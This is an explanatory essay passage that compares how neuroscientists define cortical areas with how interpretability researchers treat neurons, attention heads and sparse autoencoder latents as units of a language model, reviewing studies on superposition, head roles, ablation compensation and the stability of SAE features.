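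Activity can be widespread without involving every area equally. In the same group's wheel task, Le Merre and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of 16,148 prefrontal neurons responded to the choice and 18 per cent to the reward or its absence, but fewer than 1 per cent to the position of the image. Choice and reward responses also occurred in different parts of the prefrontal cortex. A recording cannot show which of these neurons the mouse needs for the task, because a neuron may only be receiving a signal about a decision made elsewhere. The evidence still counts against giving each area its own cognitive function, such as choice or memory, but it doesn't rule out each area making a different contribution to many functions.

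Van Essen and Glasser defend areas of this second kind, arguing that an area's local circuits and its connections to other areas together let it perform a unique set of computations. Their argument also answers Hayden's point about weighted sums, because many of a neuron's inputs come from its neighbours and the local circuit affects what happens to the other inputs.

Even researchers who have changed their minds about areas have kept some version of this idea. Steven Petersen and Evan Gordon co-wrote both *Principles of cortical areas and their implications for neuroimaging* (2024) and the study of chains. The latter describes the view that areas are uniform functional units as "held by us and many others", but gives areas a narrower role, in which each does one type of processing for several chains.

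Hayden, Heilbronner and Yoo propose principles for doing neuroscience that does not use areas as its foundation. This is reasonable advice for studies of the prefrontal cortex, where assuming that activity follows cell borders could hide the real pattern. It is less persuasive for the whole cortex. Hayden had already accepted in 2022 that areal maps are a good starting point, and that the primary visual cortex obviously has a different function from the primary motor cortex.

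### Error, scale or incommensurability?

Different criteria agree best in the primary sensory cortex. In the primary visual cortex, the layers, the myelin and the map of the visual field all change at nearly the same border. Nieuwenhuys and Glasser also matched the four strips of touch cortex, areas 3a, 3b, 1 and 2, one to one. This is probably because a large bundle of fibres carrying signals from the senses ends in each of these regions, so cells, myelin and responses all change at the edge of the area the bundle reaches. Association cortex has no such dominant input. Even in primary cortex, the criteria may agree only on the outer border, as they do in the auditory cortex.

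Some of the mismatches elsewhere are clearly errors. The Vogt school missed a large, heavily myelinated region, visible in Glasser and colleagues' scans, in the groove between the parietal and occipital lobes. Different members of the school mapped the two lobes, and Nieuwenhuys and Glasser suspect that none of them studied the groove closely. On the underside of the frontal lobe, the scan map has one area where the fibre map has five, but the scan map is unreliable there because the scanner loses much of its signal.

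It is harder to say how much of the mismatch in the temporal lobe is error. *Convolutional Neural Networks for cytoarchitectonic brain mapping at large scale* (2020) says that researchers can now reliably find borders in the cell structure of association cortex, contrary to what Bailey and von Bonin believed. But it adds that the same area can differ more between two people than two neighbouring areas differ within one brain. The temporal lobe maps may contain a great deal of error, but they differ in both method and subjects, so nobody can say how much of the mismatch would remain without that error.

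Differences of scale account for many of the partial matches. In 25 of Nieuwenhuys and Glasser's 61 matches, one area on one map corresponds to several on the other. These matches do not show which map has the right number of areas. For example, three areas on the scan map match a single area on the fibre map, but one of the three, VIP, has much more myelin on the scan map than the other two. The fibre map may have missed a border there, which would make the mismatch an error rather than a difference of scale.

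The chains and the cell-based areas are the best candidates for incommensurability. They follow different criteria, and merging whole units of one cannot produce the other. Neuroscientists have no agreed standard for choosing between them. Gordon and colleagues say that the cortex is functionally organised into chains, not areas, while Van Essen and Glasser treat areas as the main units. Better data have widened the disagreement, as one would expect if it did not come from error.

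The patches might still let researchers translate between the two. Suppose three areas each contain a patch for faces, one for places and one for objects. Grouping the nine patches by the type of processing gives the three areas, and grouping them by the type of information gives the three chains. A researcher with a map of the patches would not have to choose between areas and chains. But overlaying any two maps produces smaller pieces that fit inside both, so the translation is meaningful only if the patches have borders of their own. Encouragingly, Gordon and colleagues found the patches without using the cell borders, and the patches fit inside areas better than would be expected by chance. On average, though, about a third of each patch lies outside the area that contains most of it. If this mismatch is due to poor alignment, areas and chains are two ways of grouping the same small units.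 If it remains when researchers can measure cells and activity in the same brain, the borders do cross, and the case for incommensurability becomes much stronger.

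## Are neurons and attention heads the working units of a network?

Anatomists can spend years deciding where one cortical area ends. The borders of model neurons and attention heads are already known, because developers define them in the architecture. Any mismatch between these units and what a network does therefore cannot come from misplaced borders. But knowing the borders does not guarantee that the units match the network's functions. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing and some heads do one clear job, but many do several things, and many functions involve several neurons or heads at once.

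### Why the neuron axes are special

A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one axis per number. A researcher could describe the same point with rotated axes, just as a walker can give a position by distance north and east or by distance along two diagonal streets. The original axes deserve special attention only if something in the network treats them differently from other axes.

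In the part of a layer that holds the model neurons, the curve σ singles out particular axes because the network applies it to each coordinate separately. One common choice of σ, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With two neurons, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the point by 45 degrees first moves it to (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the calculation depends on which axes the network uses. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis.

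The residual stream has no such step. Components read from it and write to it by multiplying with weights, so rotating the weights to match cancels a rotation of the stream. For example, if a neuron with weights v reads the stream x as v · x, rotating both v and x leaves the result unchanged. The rescaling step before each component could prevent the rotations from cancelling. But *ARO* (2026) explains that the network's output stays exactly the same if the rescaling is RMSNorm, a common type that depends only on the vector's length.

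Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter model, and the model's prediction error barely changed. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that the residual streams of separately trained small transformers differ by essentially a random rotation. If so, the 300th coordinate of the stream in one model has no particular relation to the 300th in another.

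In practice, some coordinates of the stream do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer. To see whether the network needed them, they trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned equally well, and the special coordinates disappeared from the stream. The researchers suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales the update to each weight separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared Adam with a simpler algorithm that does not depend on the choice of axes, and also attributed the effect to Adam. A coordinate can therefore stand out as a side effect of training without being a unit of function.

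### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A privileged basis gives researchers a reason to examine neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of neurons that respond to a mixture of inputs, including academic citations and Korean text.

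In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as the cause. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two coordinates and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

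Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present at full strength, the readings along its two neighbours are 0.31 and those along the other two directions are −0.81, although all four should be zero. ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting a small constant before applying ReLU removes the 0.31 readings too. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, its reading rises to 0.62, which is harder to tell from a real signal.

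*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The network would fit 200 features into 100 neurons with little confusion, because few texts are both code and romance. Yet a researcher looking at any single neuron would find two unrelated meanings.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen, but considered it very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that real networks use superposition either. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that a network could have no more features than neurons but represent them along rotated axes. With two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, and a rotation would separate them completely. If the features are only rotated, a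 researcher needs different axes, but if they are in superposition, no set of axes has one for every feature, so the researcher needs more units than the layer has neurons.

### The case for neurons

If the neuron axes were arbitrary, retraining a model from a different random start should not keep producing the same neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five training runs of the same model. For each neuron in one run, they searched each of the other runs for the neuron whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the other runs' neurons, which approximates a rotation. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged across the other runs, was more than 0.5 higher with the original neurons than with the mixed ones.

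Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3 per cent) passed the test for universality, compared with 4.2 per cent in the smaller GPT-2. Most of these had a clear meaning. One responds to medical text, another to a comma in the previous token, and a third makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that ablating universal neurons significantly worsened the model's predictions.

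Because of the comparison with mixed neurons, this is good evidence that the neuron axes matter for a small minority of neurons, but it is weaker evidence about the rest. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold has no principled basis. They also looked for one-to-one matches, so they would miss a function that one neuron performs in one run and two neurons share in another.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce instead asked how many neurons a model needs for a task. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons, makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score how much each neuron contributed to the choice of verb. They then left the highest-scoring neurons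 unchanged, set all the others to their average activity, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

About 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing only those neurons' activity with averages almost eliminated the preference. Circuits built from SAE features were about the same size, so the learned units had no advantage over neurons on this task.

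Earlier studies had made neurons look worse partly because they measured the layer's output to the residual stream instead of the neurons themselves. That output combines the neurons' activity, and its axes have no special role. Measuring the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, as the rotation argument would predict. A better scoring method closed the remaining gap with SAEs, so the number of units a task seems to need depends on how researchers score them.

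Arora and colleagues also asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 by hand, in six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

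These experiments show that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each neuron has only one function. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and Korean text would seem to respond only to plural subjects in a test that uses only English sentences about secretaries and athletes. The labels are also approximate, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

Shabalin and Piotrowski followed up this work in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) by testing how consistent the meanings are. They compared neurons with the learned features of a transcoder, a wide network trained to imitate the part of a layer that holds the neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as the learned features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over the full range of activations. A neuron can therefore seem to have one meaning or several, depending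 on how strong an activation has to be to count as a response. Many recent models also have neurons whose activation can be strongly positive or negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units.

In later layers, more than half of the transcoders' feature activity came from features that closely copied a single neuron. This supports using neurons as units there, but the share was much lower in early layers. Neurons were also poor detectors of very specific concepts. The researchers took 1,500 two-word phrases, chose the feature and the neuron that best detected each one, and looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase for 75.6 per cent of the features and almost none of the neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no neuron dedicated to red. Shabalin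 and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses the specific features that the transcoders found.

### What an attention head computes

For each position i in a text, an attention head computes three short vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares the query at position i with the key at position j, which can be i itself or any earlier position:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If three positions score 2, 0 and 0, they get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

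Each head has its own attention weights, which is a good reason to treat it as a unit. Everything a head collects for one position comes from the same weighted average, so a network that needs different information from two places can collect it more cleanly with two heads. Within a head, however, GPT-2's architecture has no preferred axes, because rotating all the head's queries and keys in the same way leaves every attention score unchanged.

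Induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns such as ABABA, are the clearest case of specialisation. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identify these heads by giving a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each token in the second half, they measure how strongly each head attends to the token that came next in the first half. Because the tokens are random, the head cannot rely on familiar phrases. Induction heads also rely on other heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes three induction heads that depend on earlier heads, which attend to the previous token.

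Researchers have found other attention heads with specialized roles. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small whose main role, across the model's training data, is to lower the probability of words that the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text.

### Heads with several jobs, and jobs with several heads

Other heads do more than their names suggest. The "successor heads" in research cited by He and colleagues turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but they also help with acronyms, copying, and finding a number greater than a given one. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that a single head in a four-layer transformer had several functions, depending on the context. Ablating such a head disrupts all of its functions, so a researcher learns that the head matters but not what it does.

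Researchers can easily miss a head's secondary roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small through the ten learned features most closely tied to each, and warns that a head with one prominent role may appear to have no others. The role assigned to a head can also depend on the choice of texts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles to heads from their attention patterns, and 77 to 87 per cent of heads received the same label when the researchers drew new samples of text.

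Yin and Steinhardt found that the roles of attention heads can overlap even when the top heads for each role are different. They studied induction heads and function vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task, in 12 models learning a task from ten examples in the prompt. In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of heads for one role included none of the top 2 per cent for the other, which alone would suggest two separate types. But in most models, the top heads for one role also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other.

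This overlap affected the results of ablation. Removing induction heads seemed to harm learning from examples. But in models with more than a billion parameters, removing only those that did not also rank highly as function vector heads did little more harm than removing random heads. Much of the harm that earlier studies attributed to the loss of induction therefore probably came from the loss of the heads' other role. Some heads also started as induction heads and became function vector heads during training.

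Several heads can also share one job. In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers trained a replacement for each attention layer in two models. Each replacement consisted of thousands of narrow heads that each write to a single direction and are mostly inactive. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, about 6,000 of these replaced the 12 original heads in a layer. About 25 per cent of the replacement heads corresponded to a combination of several original heads. One of them, which performs induction only for the word "you", drew almost equally on two original heads. The replacement heads are themselves only a proposed way of dividing the layer, so the 25 per cent figure depends on how the researchers trained them.

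*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers preliminary evidence of this kind without using a learned replacement. In the model studied, heads typically gave the correct token only about 0.8 of their attention. If a head works alone, sharpening its attention should help, but doing so with the other heads active often made the model worse. The heads seem to have adjusted to one another's imperfections.

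Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested how much a head's importance depends on the others. They multiplied each head's output by a number between zero and one, called a gate, and adjusted all the gates together to keep the model's predictions accurate while closing as many as possible. They repeated this ten times on the same model with different random seeds, and counted a head as helpful if its gate stayed at least half open. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

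| Task | Helpful in all ten fits | Helpful in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Depending on the task, 42 to 67 per cent of heads were helpful in some fits but not in others, as we would expect if different combinations of heads can do the same work. Some of the variation may come from imperfect fitting. A larger share of heads was always needed for mathematics, which suggests that a head's role is more fixed for some tasks than for others.

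### What happens after an ablation

Ablation also misleads when other parts of the network make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing how much a head directly adds to the correct token's score with how much the score drops when the head is removed. If the head adds 0.5 but the score drops by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up about 0.3.

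This looks like a backup that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already working against the ablated part. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then weakened these neurons' signal in steps and measured how other parts of the network contributed to the correct answer. The contribution of part r followed a straight line:

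Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the main neurons carry no information about whether the statement is true, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite answer. The constant ownᵣ is the part's contribution when λ is 0, and γᵣ shows how that contribution changes with the signal. If ownᵣ is 1 and γᵣ is −3, the part contributes −2 in the normal model, so it pushes against the correct answer. When the main signal disappears, it contributes 1. The part follows the same rule in both cases, even though it seems to start compensating when the signal is lost. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight.

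Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted responses to intermediate signals that the researchers had not used to fit them. A backup that switched on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise, so this is good evidence against an emergency switch in these cases. But the researchers had selected parts linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

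If other heads counteract a head's effect, removing that head leaves them nothing to counteract. The researcher knows exactly which head is missing, but the change in the model's behaviour reflects both that head and the heads that counteracted it.

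## Do sparse autoencoders find a network's true features?

Because many neurons and attention heads have several functions, researchers have tried to learn better units from a network's activations, most often with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some hoped that a large enough SAE would list the features the network uses. SAEs find many units that people can interpret, and some reappear in almost every training run, while others change with the SAE's random starting weights, size or design. Even a unit that always reappears may not be one the network uses.

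### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a vector of activations x, such as the residual stream at one position in a text, and tries to rebuild it from a few learned directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the calculation in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, turns x into a list f that is usually much longer than x but is mostly zeros. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent and cannot be negative. The second step, the decoder, gives each latent a direction, which is a column of W_dec. It multiplies each direction by the latent's activation, then adds up the results and a constant vector b_dec to get x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of x.

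Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using too many latents, and λ sets its weight. In the original design, σ is ReLU and S(f) is the sum of the activations. The decoder's directions have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A third design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

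The researcher chooses how sparse f should be and how many latents the SAE has (its dictionary size). Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream. On average, only 35 to 44 latents were active at once. The loss depends only on the activations and the sparsity of f, not on what a latent means or how later layers use x.

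### Why sparsity can favour the wrong units

Suppose a network represents shapes that are either blue or red, and either squares or circles. It has four directions at right angles, one for each attribute, and represents a blue square by adding the directions for "blue" and "square". An SAE with four latents could rebuild all the inputs perfectly in two ways.

| Latents | Active per input | Sum of activations |
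|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, square, circle | 2 | 2 |
| Blue square, blue circle, red square, red circle | 1 | 1.41 |

The last figure is √2, the length of the vector for any coloured shape. The compound latents give a lower loss because they are equally accurate and sparser by both measures. An SAE trained this way would therefore have no latent for "blue", even though the network built its activations from the attributes.

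As attributes are added, the dictionary needed to cover their compounds grows faster than the one needed to cover the attributes themselves. In Leask and colleagues' example, three colours and three shapes need six attribute latents or nine compound ones. Ten of each would need 20 or 100. A small SAE may therefore have to learn the attributes, while a larger one has room for the compounds.

Researchers have found two related effects in language models. The first is feature splitting, which a team at Anthropic described in 2023. One of their SAEs had a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. If the three together cover exactly what the single latent did, the two SAEs differ only in their level of detail.

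The second effect is feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". If the direction for "lion" already includes "starts with L", the general latent can stay inactive on that word, so the SAE needs one fewer active latent. The general latent then misses a word that its label covers. Absorption is more than a difference of scale, because the words that activate the specific latent are no longer a subset of those that activate the general one.

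### Are the latents complete and indivisible?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). To test completeness, they compared the directions of latents in a larger and a smaller SAE by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They then added latents one at a time from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768, which they call stitching, and measured how the reconstruction error changed.

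Adding latents from the larger SAE tended to reduce the error when their similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, so these latents carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Adding latents with a similarity above 0.7 tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. The researchers could still use these latents by substituting them for the similar ones in the smaller SAE. By adding and swapping latents, they turned each SAE step by step into the next larger one, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

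Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, and adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some features, as well as representing others too coarsely. The error kept falling as dictionaries grew, up to the largest, so the second-largest was probably incomplete too. However, these results do not rule out a complete set of features that SAEs approach as they grow.

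To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. The direction for "Albert Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

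The language model's success shows that the parts are informative, but not that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from them. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the "Einstein" latent may have a component of its own that the parts don't capture. Better evidence for the parts is that they closely resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which makes them unlikely to be an artefact of the meta-SAE.

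Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set, and they are unsure whether one exists.

### Different starting points, different latents

Uniqueness seemed less of a problem when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size and found a close match for 94 per cent of latents. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. But they found much less agreement, mainly in larger SAEs with the TopK design.

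Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs by pairing their latents one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and the similarity was at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent.

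Training SAEs from more seeds reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, so they weren't all failures of training. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to short fragments of words.

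Agreement fell when the SAEs had more latents or a higher k, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same pattern in GPT-2. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 per cent. The results for SAEs with 16,384 latents include the following.

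| Design | Active latents | Variation explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

ReLU SAEs have the most repeatable latents but the least accurate reconstruction. Training a TopK SAE for longer makes its latents more repeatable, but about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

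The choice of k can matter even more. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on a small Pythia model for each of three values of k. About 64 per cent of latents were stable when k was 64, and 56 per cent when it was 128, but only 3 per cent when it was 256. Most latents at k = 256 had stopped activating, but even among those still active, only about 16 per cent were stable. Like the other two teams, Lim and colleagues gave every run its data in the same order, which they say probably makes SAEs easier to match. SAEs trained independently by two laboratories might therefore agree even less.

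### Each design assumes a geometry

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should expect differences between SAE designs, because each design can isolate only concepts that are arranged in a certain way in the network's activations. In a ReLU SAE, latent i is active when wᵢ · x + bᵢ is above zero, where x is the activation vector and wᵢ and bᵢ are the latent's encoder weights and bias, so the points that activate it all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU SAEs have the same limitation.

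A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each input, so each latent's boundary depends on the other latents and is more flexible. This design works best when concepts lie at different angles from the origin. But it uses the same number of latents for every input, even though concepts that vary in more ways need more latents to describe them.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the first limitation with clusters of points on a plane, each standing for a concept. They scored latents from 0 to 1, where 1 means a latent responded to every point in a cluster and to no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. In a second test, five clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80 per cent of the variation in a cluster only when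 k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, an SAE that activates latents according to their distance from x and can activate a different number of them for each input. It scored 1 for both kinds of cluster on the plane. This is weak evidence that SpaDE is better in general, because they built the clusters to expose the other designs' weaknesses. SpaDE also had the most specific latents for a vision model. But it assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and they do not claim that it is best for every purpose.

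If they are right, two well-trained SAEs can find different features, much as researchers can draw the edge of area 4 in different places depending on whether they stain cells or fibres. A researcher who knew how the network arranges its concepts could choose the right design, but SAEs are one of the main tools for finding that out.

### Features that are not single directions

All these designs give each latent one direction, but some properties seem to need more than one. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curved arrangements for colours, temperatures, ages and years in Llama 3.1 8B. They also gradually shifted the model's activations from the average position for one value to the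 average position for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the related words changed smoothly, so the arrangement affects the model's output.

SAEs can reconstruct such curves, but they split each one across many latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the model and found that each curve needed many more latents than it had dimensions. In most of the SAEs, some of the latents that represented years responded to the last digit, so they became active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. A researcher who looked at one latent at a time could easily miss that they belong to a single timeline.

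Curved features could also explain why SAEs with different seeds disagree. If points are spread evenly around a circle, three latents with directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point, using at most two latents at a time. Rotating all three directions by 60 degrees gives another set that works equally well. Each new direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the old set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latents match at the usual threshold of 0.7. The points therefore determine the plane that contains the circle, but not the three directions.

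Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They made 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but a typical feature from the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs also occupied much the same part of the space, though their individual directions differed. They do not claim that this explains every unstable latent, but where it does, the SAEs find the same larger unit and divide it differently.

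### Are the recurring latents the real ones?

One could reply that the latents that reappear are the real features and the others hardly matter. Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for this by removing latents from an SAE's reconstruction of GPT-2's activations, which they used in place of the originals. Removing stable latents, the ones that reappear, harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often. The unstable latents also responded mostly to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words.

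Stability still doesn't prove that a latent is one of the network's own units. In the example of coloured shapes, SAEs with different seeds could all learn the same four compounds. Each compound would be stable, and removing it would do great damage, even though the network built its activations from colours and shapes. Lim and colleagues found that matched latents usually respond to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. They add that only interventions on the network could show whether the latents play the same causal role.

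Another reply is that better training would make SAEs agree. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK SAEs trained on a language model. This is less different from Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent than it looks, because 0.80 is an average and 30 per cent is the share of latents above a similarity threshold. The average would be 0.80 if 70 per cent of latents had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.38.

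Song and colleagues also used artificial data with 16 known features, three present at a time. A TopK SAE recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. The other two teams found the opposite order in real networks. The difference may be because Song and colleagues gave the TopK SAE the correct number of features and the correct k, values that nobody knows for a language model.

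The mathematical guarantees for finding true features may not apply to SAEs in practice either. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) says that many dictionaries can produce the same reconstruction, and that the true one can be identified only under strong assumptions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers don't know whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet such conditions, and the usual encoder may be too simple to find the solutions the guarantees cover.

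*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest case for true features. It assumes that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, and that the features occur in every combination and at freely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, it proves that no other dictionary can describe the vectors exactly with fewer active latents, and that a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active latents. The coloured shapes do not meet these assumptions, because blue and red never occur together and every attribute has the same strength. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, a single compound latent could not reconstruct every blue square.

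Peng and colleagues also show that, with the right sparsity, small SAEs should find the most common features, and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions.

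Some features that had split came back in the largest SAEs. In an SAE with 512 latents, a latent for the prefix "a" was active on 96 per cent of the inputs that began with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent was active on only 24 per cent of them, because another latent represented "ab". With 131,072 latents, the figure was back to 95 per cent. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed more latents to be active at once in the smaller SAEs, which suggests that splitting comes mainly from too much sparsity. This could also explain Leask and colleagues' compounds, since the number of active latents in their SAEs stayed at about 43 while the dictionary grew from 3,072 latents to 98,304.

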